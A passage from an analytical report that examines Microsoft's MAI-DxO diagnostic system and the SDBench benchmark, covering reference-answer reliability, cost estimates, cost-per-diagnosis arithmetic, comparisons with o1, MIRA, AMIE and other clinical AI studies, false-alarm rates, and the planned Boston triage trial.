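Pathologists confirmed the diagnosis in many of the NEJM cases, but the emergency cases depend on the hospital's own records, where the final diagnosis may be only the treating team's best judgment. MIMIC-IV-ED includes diagnosis codes for each visit, but trained coders assign them for billing after the patient leaves the department. The project page's description suggests that the researchers used something closer to the discharge summary, which doctors may write days later.

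Either source can be wrong. If the hospital treated a patient for pneumonia and missed a clot in the lungs, the reference answer is pneumonia. A player who correctly suspects the clot may order a scan that the hospital never did. The Gatekeeper then has to generate a result that fits the rest of the file, probably a normal scan. That result would support the hospital's mistaken diagnosis, and the Judge would mark the clot as an incorrect answer.

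Hindsight also affects which answer counts as correct. An emergency doctor may see a patient with chest pain, rule out a heart attack and admit the patient without knowing the cause. That can be excellent care. Three days later, another team may find an inflamed heart lining and record it in the discharge summary. In SDBench, the player is expected to name that diagnosis too, even though the emergency doctor didn't need to know it that evening.

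Older patients often have several illnesses at once, which makes it harder to choose a single answer. Someone with heart failure may arrive with pneumonia and also be diagnosed with kidney injury before leaving. A sensible doctor would list all three. But if the researchers kept the preprint's rule against adding unrelated diseases, that list could score lower than a lucky guess at the main problem.

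The physicians and MAI-DxO were scored against the same reference answers, so errors in those answers can't easily create a lead this large. Such errors could matter much more in a comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

### Who is in danger, and what comes first?

An emergency doctor has to decide what to do before knowing what is wrong. A patient who can't breathe needs oxygen before anyone knows whether the cause is asthma, pneumonia or heart failure. When several patients arrive together, the doctor also has to choose whom to see first. On SDBench, a player who asks about family history before ordering a heart tracing for crushing chest pain can get the same accuracy score as one who orders the tracing at once.

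A doctor can be highly accurate and still miss the most dangerous cases. If 97 of 100 patients with similar chest pain have a strained muscle and three have a clot in the lungs, a doctor who diagnoses a strain every time, without further tests, is 97% accurate and spends very little on testing, but the three patients with clots may die. Emergency doctors spend much of their effort ruling out unlikely diseases that kill quickly, and a score that counts every wrong diagnosis equally barely reflects that work.

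The simulation also leaves out time. Kansal, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multimodal Clinical Monitoring in the Emergency Department (MC-MED)* that MIMIC-IV records vital signs only infrequently during emergency visits. Emergency patients can change quickly, and a fall in blood pressure over 20 minutes may be more informative than any single reading. A case built from these records can't show changes that nobody wrote down. The player also gets a biopsy result as quickly as a pulse rate, and so never has to decide whether a patient can safely wait for it.

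Researchers can test some of these skills with hospital records. PhysioNet lists a corpus by Shen and Guo with 9,629 triage cases drawn from MIMIC-IV, and a benchmark by Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff that includes predicting which emergency patients will deteriorate. MAI-DxO's 80.3% doesn't measure how well it does either task. 字母榜 reports that Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess to find out whether the system can help with triage. The study would test it on live patients, though at the same hospital that supplied the 325 records.

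## Did MAI-DxO diagnose at lower cost than physicians?

MAI-DxO cost less than physicians in some configurations but not in others. The version that scored 83.2% on the NEJM cases spent about $5,430 per case on visits and tests, 15% more than physicians with reference materials. Two versions with spending limits cost less than half as much as the physicians and were still more than twice as accurate. These costs are estimates for simulated cases.

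| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per NEJM case |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO, no spending limit | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO, budgeted | 80.9% | $2,241 |
| MAI-DxO, tighter budget | 79.6% | $1,303 |
| GPT-5 with the short prompt | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| Physicians with reference materials | 36.1% | $4,725 |

字母榜 gives the cost for plain GPT-5, and Antipov gives the cost under the tighter budget. Antipov concludes that the results don't support the claim that AI always chooses the cheaper route to a diagnosis.

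Microsoft is less careful in its own summary, claiming that the system works at "half or even one third of the cost" (quoted in Yildirim, 2026, *Microsoft Says Its New AI Is More Than Twice as Good*). 박 reports this as a comparison with existing systems, while EconoTimes reports that a "cost-optimized version" with 81% accuracy cut costs by more than half.

The claim roughly fits the budgeted versions, which cost 47% and 28% as much as the physicians, but not the version that scored 83%, which cost 115% as much as the physicians and 65% as much as plain GPT-5. Readers could easily think that a single version achieved both the highest accuracy and the lowest cost. The summary of IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) credits MAI-DxO with higher accuracy and lower estimated testing costs without specifying a version.

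### How the researchers estimated costs

SDBench charges for visits and tests. In the preprint, a visit cost $300 and covered any unbroken series of questions, including questions about the physical examination. Ordering a test ended the visit, so asking another question afterward cost another $300.

In the Erdheim-Chester case, MAI-DxO asked all 15 of its questions before ordering a test, so they counted as a single visit. If it had ordered a blood test halfway through, the questions would have cost $600.

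This rule may have made the physicians look more expensive than they were. The 2025 group averaged 6.6 questions and 7.2 tests per case, making one request at a time. A doctor who asked all the questions first would have been charged $300 for them, but one who ordered a test after every question would have been charged nearly $2,000. On a real ward, a doctor can usually return to a patient with another question without adding $300 to the bill.

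Players order tests in ordinary words, so a language model translates each order into CPT codes, the standard codes for billing medical services in the US. The software then looks up each code in a price list. In the preprint, the prices came from a 2023 list that a large US health system had published under federal price transparency rules.

Nori and colleagues report that the 2025 software found relevant codes for more than 98% of tests, and that a language model estimated the price of the rest. But one order can need several codes. MAI-DxO's biopsy order in the Erdheim-Chester case included a CT scan to guide the needle, the tissue sample and stains for five proteins. If the software missed the code for one of these, its estimate of the biopsy's cost would be too low. The preprint doesn't mention any check by professional billing staff, so we don't know how often this happened.

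The estimates leave out the cost of running the AI, although Сизов mistakenly describes them as that cost. In the preprint, running the model cost about $0.15 per case. Even if a newer model cost a hundred times as much, it would add about $15 to a bill of thousands of dollars.

Physicians in the preprint spent an average of $2,963 per case, which isn't comparable with the $4,725 in the *Science* study. The earlier group worked without reference materials, while the later group could look up more diseases and may have ordered more tests as a result. The researchers may also have changed their prices between the two versions, so the difference between the averages doesn't measure how much the reference materials added to the cost.

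### The frontier between accuracy and cost

The researchers compare the options on accuracy and cost using a Pareto frontier. An option is on the frontier if no other option is better on one measure and at least as good on the other.

Plain GPT-5 isn't on the frontier, because all three versions of MAI-DxO in the table were cheaper and more accurate. The physicians aren't on it either, because both budgeted versions were also cheaper and more accurate than they were. The version without a spending limit was more accurate than the physicians but cost $705 more.

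All three versions of MAI-DxO are on the frontier because the more accurate versions cost more. The preprint's claim that MAI-DxO was more accurate than the alternatives at any price therefore applies to the whole range of configurations, but a hospital would have to choose one.

Out of 304 cases, the version without a budget limit solved seven more than the budgeted version, which solved four more than the version with the tighter budget. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, whereas the differences in cost are large. On these figures, the tighter budget looks like the best starting point unless a missed diagnosis would be extremely harmful.

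### How much did the orchestrator save?

With the five roles, diagnosis cost $2,979 (35%) less per case than with GPT-5 alone. This saving is better evidence that the orchestrator helps than its 13 extra correct diagnoses. The saving was similar in the preprint, where the orchestrator cut o3's costs by 40%, from $7,850 to $4,735.

Part of the reason is that the plain models spent so much. Their short baseline prompt didn't mention cost, whereas MAI-DxO includes a persona, Dr. Stewardship, assigned to argue for cheaper tests. Adding a sentence about cost to the baseline prompt might produce some of the same saving, which would be easy to test.

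The saving was much smaller with GPT-5.5. MAI-DxO was only slightly cheaper than the plain model on the NEJM cases, according to both Сизов and Begeek. On the emergency cases, the orchestrator made little difference to the cost with either model, perhaps because common illnesses need fewer expensive tests, which would leave Dr. Stewardship with less to veto. Neither report gives the physicians' costs on the emergency cases, so neither allows the comparison that matters most for everyday care.

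### Cost per correct diagnosis

Dividing the average cost by the accuracy gives the amount spent for each correct diagnosis. For MAI-DxO without a spending limit, this is

$5,430 / 0.832 ≈ $6,530

and for the physicians it is

$4,725 / 0.361 ≈ $13,090

Per correct diagnosis, even the most expensive version of MAI-DxO in the table cost half as much as the physicians. The budgeted versions cost about $2,770 and $1,640, and plain GPT-5 cost about $10,660.

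The ratio can be misleading, though, because it includes the money wasted on wrong diagnoses but not the harm they do. A doctor who asked a few questions for $300, ordered no tests and was right 10% of the time would spend $3,000 per correct diagnosis. That is less than half as much as MAI-DxO at its most accurate, but the doctor would misdiagnose 90 patients out of 100.

A better calculation puts a price on mistakes. If C is the average cost of the investigation, p is the accuracy and L is the average harm from a wrong diagnosis in dollars, the total cost per patient is

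C + (1 − p) × L

The table shows this total for two made-up values of L.

| | Total if a mistake costs $10,000 | Total if a mistake costs $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO, no spending limit | $7,110 | $39,030 |
| MAI-DxO, budgeted | $4,151 | $40,441 |
| MAI-DxO, tighter budget | $3,343 | $42,103 |
| GPT-5 with the short prompt | $10,519 | $50,609 |
| Physicians with reference materials | $11,115 | $132,525 |

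When the cost of mistakes is included, the version without a limit costs less than the physicians if each mistake costs more than about $1,500. Missing a serious disease will usually cost more than that, so the extra $705 for visits and tests matters little if the difference in accuracy is real.

Choosing between the versions of MAI-DxO is harder. The version with the tighter budget has the lowest total cost if a mistake costs less than about $72,000. Above about $139,000, removing the budget limit is worthwhile. Missing a curable cancer could justify removing it, but missing a disease with no treatment might not. These thresholds are very rough because they depend on differences of only four and seven cases.

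The calculation also puts the physicians at a disadvantage because it assumes that every wrong answer leads to the full harm. A generalist who is stuck on a real case can refer the patient to another doctor, who can use the results of the tests already done, so the money spent on them isn't wasted.

### How solid is the $705 difference?

Without a spending limit, MAI-DxO cost $705 more than the physicians, a gap small enough that details of the study's design could reverse it. MAI-DxO ordered tests in batches, while the physicians ordered them one at a time and could stop once they had an answer. On the preprint's 56 hidden cases, the o3 version of MAI-DxO cost $5,084 with batches and $3,991 without them. If the GPT-5 version saved the same proportion, its cost would fall from $5,430 to about $4,260, less than the physicians spent.

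Another detail works in MAI-DxO's favour. Its average covers all 304 cases, but the physicians worked only on the hidden ones, which seem to have been more expensive. The o3 version cost $4,735 per case on the full set, assuming it was the same configuration, so the hidden cases cost about 7% more. Adjusting for both details gives

$5,430 × (3,991 / 4,735) ≈ $4,580

which is almost the same as the physicians' $4,725. Applying ratios from o3 to GPT-5 is crude, but it suggests that the two costs are roughly level.

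The budgeted versions have a much larger lead, but they had the budget tracker, and the preprint describes nothing similar for the physicians. Physicians who saw a running total and had a $2,241 budget would probably have spent less too, though their accuracy might have dropped a little. A comparison on equal terms would show how much of the saving comes from better choices and how much from having a budget.

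### What the estimates leave out

American hospitals publish list prices, but insurers negotiate discounts, so the amount paid can be much lower. Published prices may also leave out some fees. UC San Diego Health, for example, warns on its *Price Transparency* page that its estimates don't guarantee the final bill and exclude the fees of physicians, radiologists, anaesthetists and pathologists. A CT-guided biopsy needs at least two of these specialists.

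If every price were half as high, MAI-DxO without a limit would still cost 15% more than the physicians. The comparison would change only if some services were discounted more than others. A large discount on scans, for example, would lower the bill more for whichever side ordered more of them. 박 reports that Microsoft is releasing its cost-estimation algorithm, so researchers with the saved orders could recalculate the bills using other hospitals' prices without running the cases again.

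Nori and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates also omit the time doctors spend writing reports, machine maintenance and patients' travel. They call the estimates "first-order approximations" but argue that they are still useful for comparison because the same method applies to every player. This argument is reasonable for errors that affect every player equally, but weaker for factors that depend on how a player investigates, most importantly time.

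Suppose three tests take one, two and five days. Ordering them together takes five days, while ordering each one after seeing the previous result can take eight. If a hospital bed costs $3,000 a day (an invented figure), the three extra days add $9,000, more than the average bill for any player in the study. Ordering one test at a time therefore keeps costs low on SDBench but could be very expensive in a hospital. A patient at home, however, may prefer to wait a few days and avoid an unnecessary test.

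The researchers use money partly as a stand-in for the other burdens of testing, such as invasiveness and waiting. That works for a blood test, which is usually cheap, quick and safe. But a budget in dollars doesn't distinguish between tests that cost the same, even when their risks differ. An MRI and a needle biopsy could have similar prices, but only the biopsy can cause internal bleeding. A CT scan exposes the patient to radiation, which matters more for a child than for an 80-year-old.

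The simulation also makes some of the riskiest tests look better value than they are, because the Gatekeeper tends to return clear results. If one real biopsy in ten missed the diseased tissue and the doctor repeated it until it worked, patients would need an average of about 1.11 biopsies each (1 / 0.9). Biopsies would then cost 11% more, and some patients would need a second one.

The NEJM cases include no healthy people. Extra tests on healthy people can reveal harmless abnormalities that lead to more scans and biopsies, so MAI-DxO's cost for someone who needs only reassurance is unknown.

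## Do other studies of AI diagnosis point the same way?

Other studies mostly point the same way. Studies from Harvard, Dresden and Google also found that language models diagnose about as well as physicians, or better. On emergency patients, though, the models led by at most 18 percentage points, compared with 33.5 for MAI-DxO. The main contrary result comes from Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, where researchers found that models are much better at naming the final diagnosis than at listing the diseases a doctor should consider along the way.

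### Second opinions in an emergency department

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested OpenAI's o1 on the records of 79 randomly chosen emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess. *Science* published the study on 30 April 2026, with 76 patients. The researchers stopped each record at three points: triage, the first emergency doctor's assessment, and admission to a ward or intensive care. At each point, o1 and two attending physicians (fully trained senior doctors) each used the information available so far to write a list of possible diagnoses. A list passed if it contained the right disease or something very close.

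| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| First emergency doctor | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

At triage, when the least information was available, o1 had its largest lead. By admission, it was only three patients ahead of the stronger physician, which could easily be chance. Its triage lead over that physician was nine patients, but its score had a margin of error of about ten points. In the *Science* version, o1 scored 67% at triage and the physicians scored 55% and 50%.

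Two other attending physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them. They also tried to guess whether each list came from a person or a model, and more than 80% of the time they said they couldn't tell. They are therefore unlikely to have favoured the model for its style.

The study avoids one of the biggest doubts about SDBench, because o1 read real hospital notes rather than test results invented by the Gatekeeper. But it did not test whether o1 could choose the right questions and tests, which SDBench was built to measure. The hospital's staff had already chosen them, and o1 only interpreted the results. The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept, since an exact diagnosis is often not the main concern in an emergency department.

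The same team gave o1-preview, an earlier version of the model, 143 NEJM conference cases from 2021 to September 2024. Most of these must also be in Microsoft's collection. The model listed the right disease in 78% of cases but ranked it first in only 52%. It scored 79.8% on cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% on later ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. This fits the other evidence that memorisation doesn't explain most of the NEJM scores, although there were only about 34 later cases.

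### An agent inside a hospital record system

The system most similar to MAI-DxO is MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action), which a team led from Dresden described in *Nature* in June 2026. According to TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026), the researchers recreated more than 500 real emergency cases in a simulated record system. MIRA interviews a simulated patient, orders tests, prescribes drugs and decides whether to admit the patient. It has 11 tools and more than 85,000 possible actions, the same set the physicians in the study used.

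MIRA averaged 87.8% and the physicians 78.1%, according to *堪比内科医生，科学家开发医疗AI模型管理患者*, a Chinese science newspaper report by 冯 (2026). Accounts differ on who those physicians were. 冯 describes a panel of six from several specialties, while the cardiologist Eric Topol, in *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, describes four board-certified physicians and a weaker group that included residents, who are still in training. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which shares authors with the MIRA paper, reports that the four board-certified physicians got 225 of 290 cases right (77.6%), so the 78.1% probably refers to the same four.

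MIRA outscored physicians by about ten points, less than a third of MAI-DxO's lead on emergency cases, even though both sets of cases draw on records from Beth Israel Deaconess. Most of the difference comes from the physicians' scores, which were 78% in the MIRA study and 47% in the MAI-DxO study. The two AI systems scored within eight points of each other.

The choice of cases may explain much of this. The 290 cases were a random sample from a set of 437 covering seven diseases, and 277 of those patients had either appendicitis or cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder. A doctor who starts every case by considering these two diseases will have the correct diagnosis in mind more often than not. If Microsoft's emergency cases cover a wider range of diseases, its physicians had a harder job.

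Bao and colleagues show that a score depends strongly on the mix of diseases tested. They ran a successor, MIRA-v2, on 546 admissions covering 12 diseases, with each of three language models. Its average scores ranged from 86% to 92%, but its scores for individual diseases varied greatly.

| Disease | Patients | MIRA-v2's accuracy across the three models |
|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 148 | 98.5–99.2% |
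| Cholecystitis | 129 | 81.2–91.0% |
| Pneumonia | 21 | 37.1–53.3% |
| Bleeding around the brain | 7 | 22.9–40.0% |

The best of the three models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.7%. Counting all 12 diseases equally would lower its average to about 82%, even though its performance on each disease would be the same.

The paper's main subject is another system, Decision2Care, which doesn't use written reasoning. Its model assigns a probability to every option at each step, and fixed rules turn those probabilities into actions. For one patient whose gallbladder had been removed, it raised its estimated probability of a clot in the lungs from 0.45 to 0.96 after a chest CT. MAI-DxO's printed remarks don't include such probabilities.

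The researchers can also delete a result and run the case again. When they left out two blood tests for pancreatic enzymes, accuracy on pancreatitis fell by 54 points, while leaving out the scans made no difference. Decision2Care averaged 86.5%, taking about two seconds and costing a fraction of a cent per case. A diagnostic agent doesn't seem to need a long debate to do well, at least on familiar diseases.

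None of these simulations involves much time pressure. In *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026) tested a model in four acute care scenarios that required it to interpret text, sound and images as events unfolded. They compared it with an expert emergency physician and with more than 14,000 attempts by medical students, and concluded that the model could stabilise patients and solve complex cases. Four scenarios are too few for a useful accuracy figure, but they cover skills that SDBench leaves out.

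### AMIE, over several visits and with real patients

Google's AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, began as a system for diagnostic conversations. Saab, Stutz and colleagues extended it to care over several visits, where the doctor has to follow a disease and adjust the treatment. Their paper, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, also came out in *Nature* in June 2026.

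The researchers compared AMIE with 21 primary care doctors on 100 invented cases in five specialties. AMIE matched the doctors on management reasoning overall. It was better at choosing precise treatments and tests and at following clinical guidelines, according to a press release from Nature Asia (2026). However, 冯 reports that the cases were meant to reflect British guidance and that AMIE checks its plans against guidelines as it works. A test built around guidelines suits a system that can read them at length during a consultation, and is weaker evidence of how well the system would manage patients whom no guideline quite fits.

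Of these studies, only AMIE's clinic study involved live patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults at a Beth Israel Deaconess clinic chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. The analysis covered the 98 who then saw their doctor. *The Lancet* published the study in October 2026 (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*).

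A physician watched every chat and never had to stop one for safety. Supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The preprint mentions three such occasions. In one, AMIE treated a past operation as upcoming.

Eight weeks after the appointment, a panel of doctors read each patient's chart and settled on a final diagnosis. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list of up to seven diseases for 90% of patients, in the top three for 75%, and first for 56%. Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinic's doctors, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but they rated the clinic doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

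A tie is a good result for AMIE, because it had only the typed conversation to go on, while the doctors could also draw on the appointment itself. But the doctors had received AMIE's transcript, including its list of possible diagnoses, before they saw the patient, so AMIE may have influenced some of their diagnoses.

The same problem affects the accuracy figures. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so the reference answer was usually the judgment of a doctor who might have read AMIE's list. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher for these patients than for the 46 with a confirmed diagnosis. That could be because their illnesses were simpler, or because the doctors had followed AMIE's suggestions.

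Patients also had to speak English, use a computer rather than a phone, and have a single non-emergency complaint, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health. Even so, two people had to drop out because they wanted to discuss something other than the complaint in their chart, which doesn't happen with a simulated patient built from a finished record.

The technology news site The Decoder points out that MIRA and the version of AMIE in the *Nature* paper both ran on models that were outdated by the time of publication. Newer models would probably score higher, as GPT-5.5 did with MAI-DxO.

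### Good answers, poor lists

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, reach a much less favourable conclusion. They gave 21 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, 29 teaching cases from the *MSD Manual*, a medical reference work. Each case unfolds in stages, with questions about the possible diseases (the differential diagnosis), the tests, the final diagnosis and the treatment. According to Mass General Brigham, all the models got more than 90% of final diagnoses right when given the full information. On the differential diagnosis questions, they often failed more than 80% of the time.

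Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on one answer too early, whereas doctors keep several possibilities open. They warn that benchmarks that reward only the final answer, as SDBench does, encourage models to settle early.

But the 80% figure owes a lot to the marking. Each question asked the model to select every correct option from a list, and an answer failed if it missed one or included a wrong one. Suppose a question lists ten diseases and a model has an 85% chance of classifying each one correctly. If the ten judgments are independent, its chance of getting the whole question right is

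0.85^10 ≈ 20%

so a model that is right about most of the diseases fails 80% of the questions. On another measure in the same paper, which seems to give partial credit, the models scored about 21 points lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis. That is still a real weakness, but nothing like the gap between failing 10% of the time and failing 80%.

The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off, so some of the models performed below their best. They didn't test physicians, who might also have failed most of these questions if marked in the same way.

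The result is compatible with o1's success at triage because Rao and colleagues tested whether the list of diagnoses was complete and free of mistakes, while Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested whether it included the right disease. Brodeur and Buckley's team also ran one test of completeness, on 18 teaching cases with diseases that a doctor must not miss. In the median case, o1-preview listed 92% of those diseases at triage, which wasn't significantly better than attending physicians or residents. These results give some reason to think that the models' advantage is smaller in ruling out dangerous diseases than in naming the right one.

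The Dr. Challenger role in MAI-DxO is meant to correct a similar fault. Checking the panel's lists of possible diagnoses for missing dangerous conditions would be a fairly easy way to test whether the five roles fix the problem the Boston researchers describe.

### Do doctors diagnose better with AI?

All the comparisons so far are between software and doctors, but most hospitals would have doctors use the software. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues include figures from two earlier studies in which physicians worked with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The scores are medians out of 100, based on expert-written marking schemes that cover reasoning as well as the final answer.

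| | Six diagnostic cases | Five treatment cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 92 | 42 |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 76 | 41 |
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 74 | 34 |

On the diagnostic cases, GPT-4 alone scored 18 points more than physicians with ordinary resources, but physicians who could use GPT-4 scored only two points more. On the treatment cases, physicians with GPT-4 scored seven points more than those without it, matching GPT-4 alone. Access to a good model doesn't guarantee that a doctor will perform as well as the model does. The doctors may have asked it the wrong questions or dismissed suggestions they disagreed with.

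Some arithmetic with the NEJM scores, 83.2% for MAI-DxO and 36.1% for physicians with reference materials, shows how much depends on the doctor's response. A physician who follows the system in a random half of the cases would be right in about 60%. If the two make their mistakes independently, and the physician always recognises which of them is right, the pair would reach

1 − (1 − 0.832) × (1 − 0.361) ≈ 89%

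A physician who ignores the system stays at 36% accuracy. The true figure for a working doctor could be almost anywhere in this range, and knowing MAI-DxO's accuracy and the doctor's unaided accuracy isn't enough to narrow it down.

The GPT-4 figures are a poor guide to 2026 because today's models are far stronger and many doctors have had years of practice using AI. The figures also come from only 11 cases in all, and the scores varied a lot.

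AMIE's clinic study was closer to assisted practice, and doctors said the transcripts helped them prepare. But 16 of the 60 surveys they returned came from appointments where the doctor hadn't had a chance to read the material. The study also had no comparison group of patients who saw a doctor without AMIE, so it can't show whether anyone got a better diagnosis.

### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

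The scores for AMIE (90%), MIRA (88%), MAI-DxO (80%) and o1 (66%) are not directly comparable, because each measures something different.

| | Who chose the questions and tests | What counted as correct | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO, emergency cases | The AI | One final diagnosis, right or nearly right | 80% | 47% |
| MIRA | The AI | The diagnosis in the hospital record | 88% | 78% |
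| o1 at triage | Hospital staff | Right or very close, anywhere on the list | 66% | 54% and 48% |
| AMIE in the clinic | The AI, with questions only | Right or very close, on a list of up to seven | 90% | Not scored this way |

AMIE ranks first only because its marking rule allows more than one answer. If it had to give a single answer, as MAI-DxO does, it would drop to 56% and rank last. Ranking last wouldn't make it the worst system, because it had no test results and was talking to real people about everyday complaints, and in many cases nobody ever confirmed the diagnosis.

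The gap between the AI and the physicians within one study is more informative, because both were scored on the same cases in the same way. But it still depends on which doctors took part and what they were allowed to use. Physicians' scores on emergency cases range from 47% to 78% across these studies, a wider spread than most of the gaps between physicians and AI.

The studies agree only that, given a patient's information as text, a strong language model names the disease about as often as a physician does, and usually more often. This held for several models, for both famous teaching cases and ordinary hospital records, and with both human and automatic graders. None of the studies shows that patients recover sooner or suffer fewer errors when a doctor uses such a system.

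These studies are also not fully independent, because several share a hospital and some share researchers. The emergency records in the Microsoft, Harvard and MIRA-v2 studies all come from Beth Israel Deaconess, AMIE was tested with patients there, and Microsoft plans a clinical study there too. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft is an author of the MAI-DxO preprint and the Harvard study. Adam Rodman, a physician at Beth Israel Deaconess, helped lead the Harvard study and the AMIE clinic study. If that hospital's notes are unusually thorough, or its patients are unusually well investigated, all of these results could be a little too optimistic. Bao and colleagues did test, on records from Stanford, how well Decision2Care predicted deaths.

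## What would have to be shown with real patients?

Microsoft would have to show that MAI-DxO recognises when a patient has nothing serious, that it can work with the patchy answers real people give, and that patients do better when a hospital uses it. SDBench can't test any of this. The NEJM set contains no healthy people or harmless complaints, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false positives, where a system reports a disease the patient doesn't have. The emergency cases probably can't measure them either, because those patients seem to have been ill enough for the hospital to admit them.

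### How many alarms would be false?

Take a hypothetical group of 1,000 primary care patients, 20 of whom have a serious disease. A system finds 83% of the 20, or about 17, and misses three. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, which is 49 people. The doctor gets 66 alarms, and only 17 of them, about a quarter, are right. (The 83% is MAI-DxO's NEJM score, used here as a stand-in. Its real detection rate in primary care is unknown, and so is its rate of false alarms.)

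Bayes' rule gives the general formula:

share of alarms that are right = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

where b is the base rate, the share of patients who have the disease, s is the share of those patients the system finds, and f is the share of everyone else it wrongly flags. The table keeps s at 83% and f at 5% and changes only the base rate.

| Patients with a serious disease | Right alarms per 1,000 patients | False alarms per 1,000 patients | Share of alarms that are right |
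|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, as in the NEJM cases | 830 | 0 | 100% |
| 20% | 166 | 40 | 81% |
| 2% | 17 | 49 | 25% |
| 0.2% | 2 | 50 | 3% |

In the first row, f has no effect because nobody is healthy. A system that diagnosed every healthy person with a serious illness would get the same NEJM score as one that never did.

Primary care belongs near the bottom of the table, because most people who see a family doctor about tiredness or a headache have something that will pass. Much of the doctor's skill lies in deciding whom to leave alone. Whether one correct alarm in four is acceptable depends on what each alarm leads to. A repeat blood test is a minor burden. But if each of the 49 healthy people had an investigation costing $1,303, the average for MAI-DxO under its tighter budget on the NEJM cases, the total would be about $64,000, or roughly $3,800 for every serious disease found. Some of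 them would also have had an unnecessary biopsy.

Human staff raise false alarms too, so the AI's false alarm rate should be compared with theirs on the same patients. epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025) summarises a study of 46,912 visits to six emergency departments in New York's Mount Sinai hospital group, where triage nurses predicted which visitors the hospital would admit. They correctly identified 64.8% of those it admitted and 85.7% of those it didn't. Together with their overall accuracy of 81.6%, these figures imply that about one visitor in five was admitted, and that only about half of the nurses' predictions of admission were correct. For a machine learning model, about 61% of such predictions were correct.

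Microsoft could get a first estimate for MAI-DxO without involving any patients. The Beth Israel Deaconess database includes people who went home from the emergency department. Researchers could build cases from those who didn't come back within, say, 30 days, and count "no further tests needed" as the right answer. They wouldn't know if someone had gone to a different hospital, but the estimate would still be useful.

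The Gatekeeper would need a change first. Laboratories usually set the normal range for a blood test so that it covers 95% of healthy people, which means that one healthy person in 20 falls outside it. With 20 independent measurements, the chance that a healthy person has at least one abnormal result is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

The Gatekeeper would tend to generate 20 normal results for a healthy patient, so it would have to include stray abnormal values at a realistic rate.

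### Examinations, images and answers

When a test-taker on SDBench asks about a patient's abdomen, the reply describes what a doctor supposedly felt. In a clinic, someone has to examine the patient first, and an inexperienced examiner can miss signs such as heart murmurs, rashes and weak reflexes, or find ones that aren't there. A language model can't do the examination, so its accuracy would depend on who does it and how well.

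The benchmark also replaces X-rays, scans and heart tracings with written findings. If a diagnosis always depended on one image, and whoever read it was right 90% of the time, a score of 83% would drop to about 75% (0.83 × 0.9). This matters more in the remote clinics that Nori and colleagues hope to help than in a large hospital, where a radiologist would usually write the report anyway.

Patients' answers are probably the biggest difference. The simulated patient forgets nothing, understands every question and answers in medical terms. In the scurvy case, MAI-DxO combined four facts about the patient. A real patient might not think an old stomach operation had anything to do with falling over. If he had a 90% chance of mentioning each fact, independently of the others, he would mention all four only 66% of the time (0.9^4). A good interviewer can ask again, and a doctor can see the missing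 teeth, so one omission may not prevent the diagnosis. But omissions make the task harder in a way that SDBench doesn't measure.

Some patients can't describe a clear symptom. In the opinion column *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, Basu (2026) argues that AI triage can be good at spotting someone at risk of a heart attack and still fail a woman who says she feels "just off". Every SDBench case opens with a complaint that a clinician has already put into words.

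SDBench also stops once the player names a disease, so it doesn't test treatment decisions or patient outcomes. A correct diagnosis helps a patient only if it changes the treatment in time. An earlier diagnosis may make no difference if the ward team would have found the same disease the next morning, but an hour can matter a great deal for a blocked artery in the heart.

### The planned study in Boston

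Microsoft's next study, at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, will test how well MAI-DxO can triage patients in emergency department waiting rooms, Lapid reports. Patients are expected to interact with the system themselves, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations, according to EconoTimes. 字母榜 says the hope is that the system's follow-up questions might uncover signs of serious illness and help staff reach those patients sooner.

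Accounts differ on whether the study has begun. 박 reported on 23 October that Microsoft had started clinical research with real patients. A day later, EconoTimes described the study as planned and noted that Microsoft had given no start date. 字母榜 wrote on 27 October that there were no clinical results yet. Most likely, the partnership had started but the testing of patients hadn't.

None of these four accounts gives the number of patients, a protocol, a trial registration or any safeguards. The protocol matters because researchers could judge triage success by how often MAI-DxO agrees with the doctors, how often it names the right disease, or how well it predicts who will need intensive care. If they register their main measure before the first patient takes part, they can't switch to a more flattering one afterwards.

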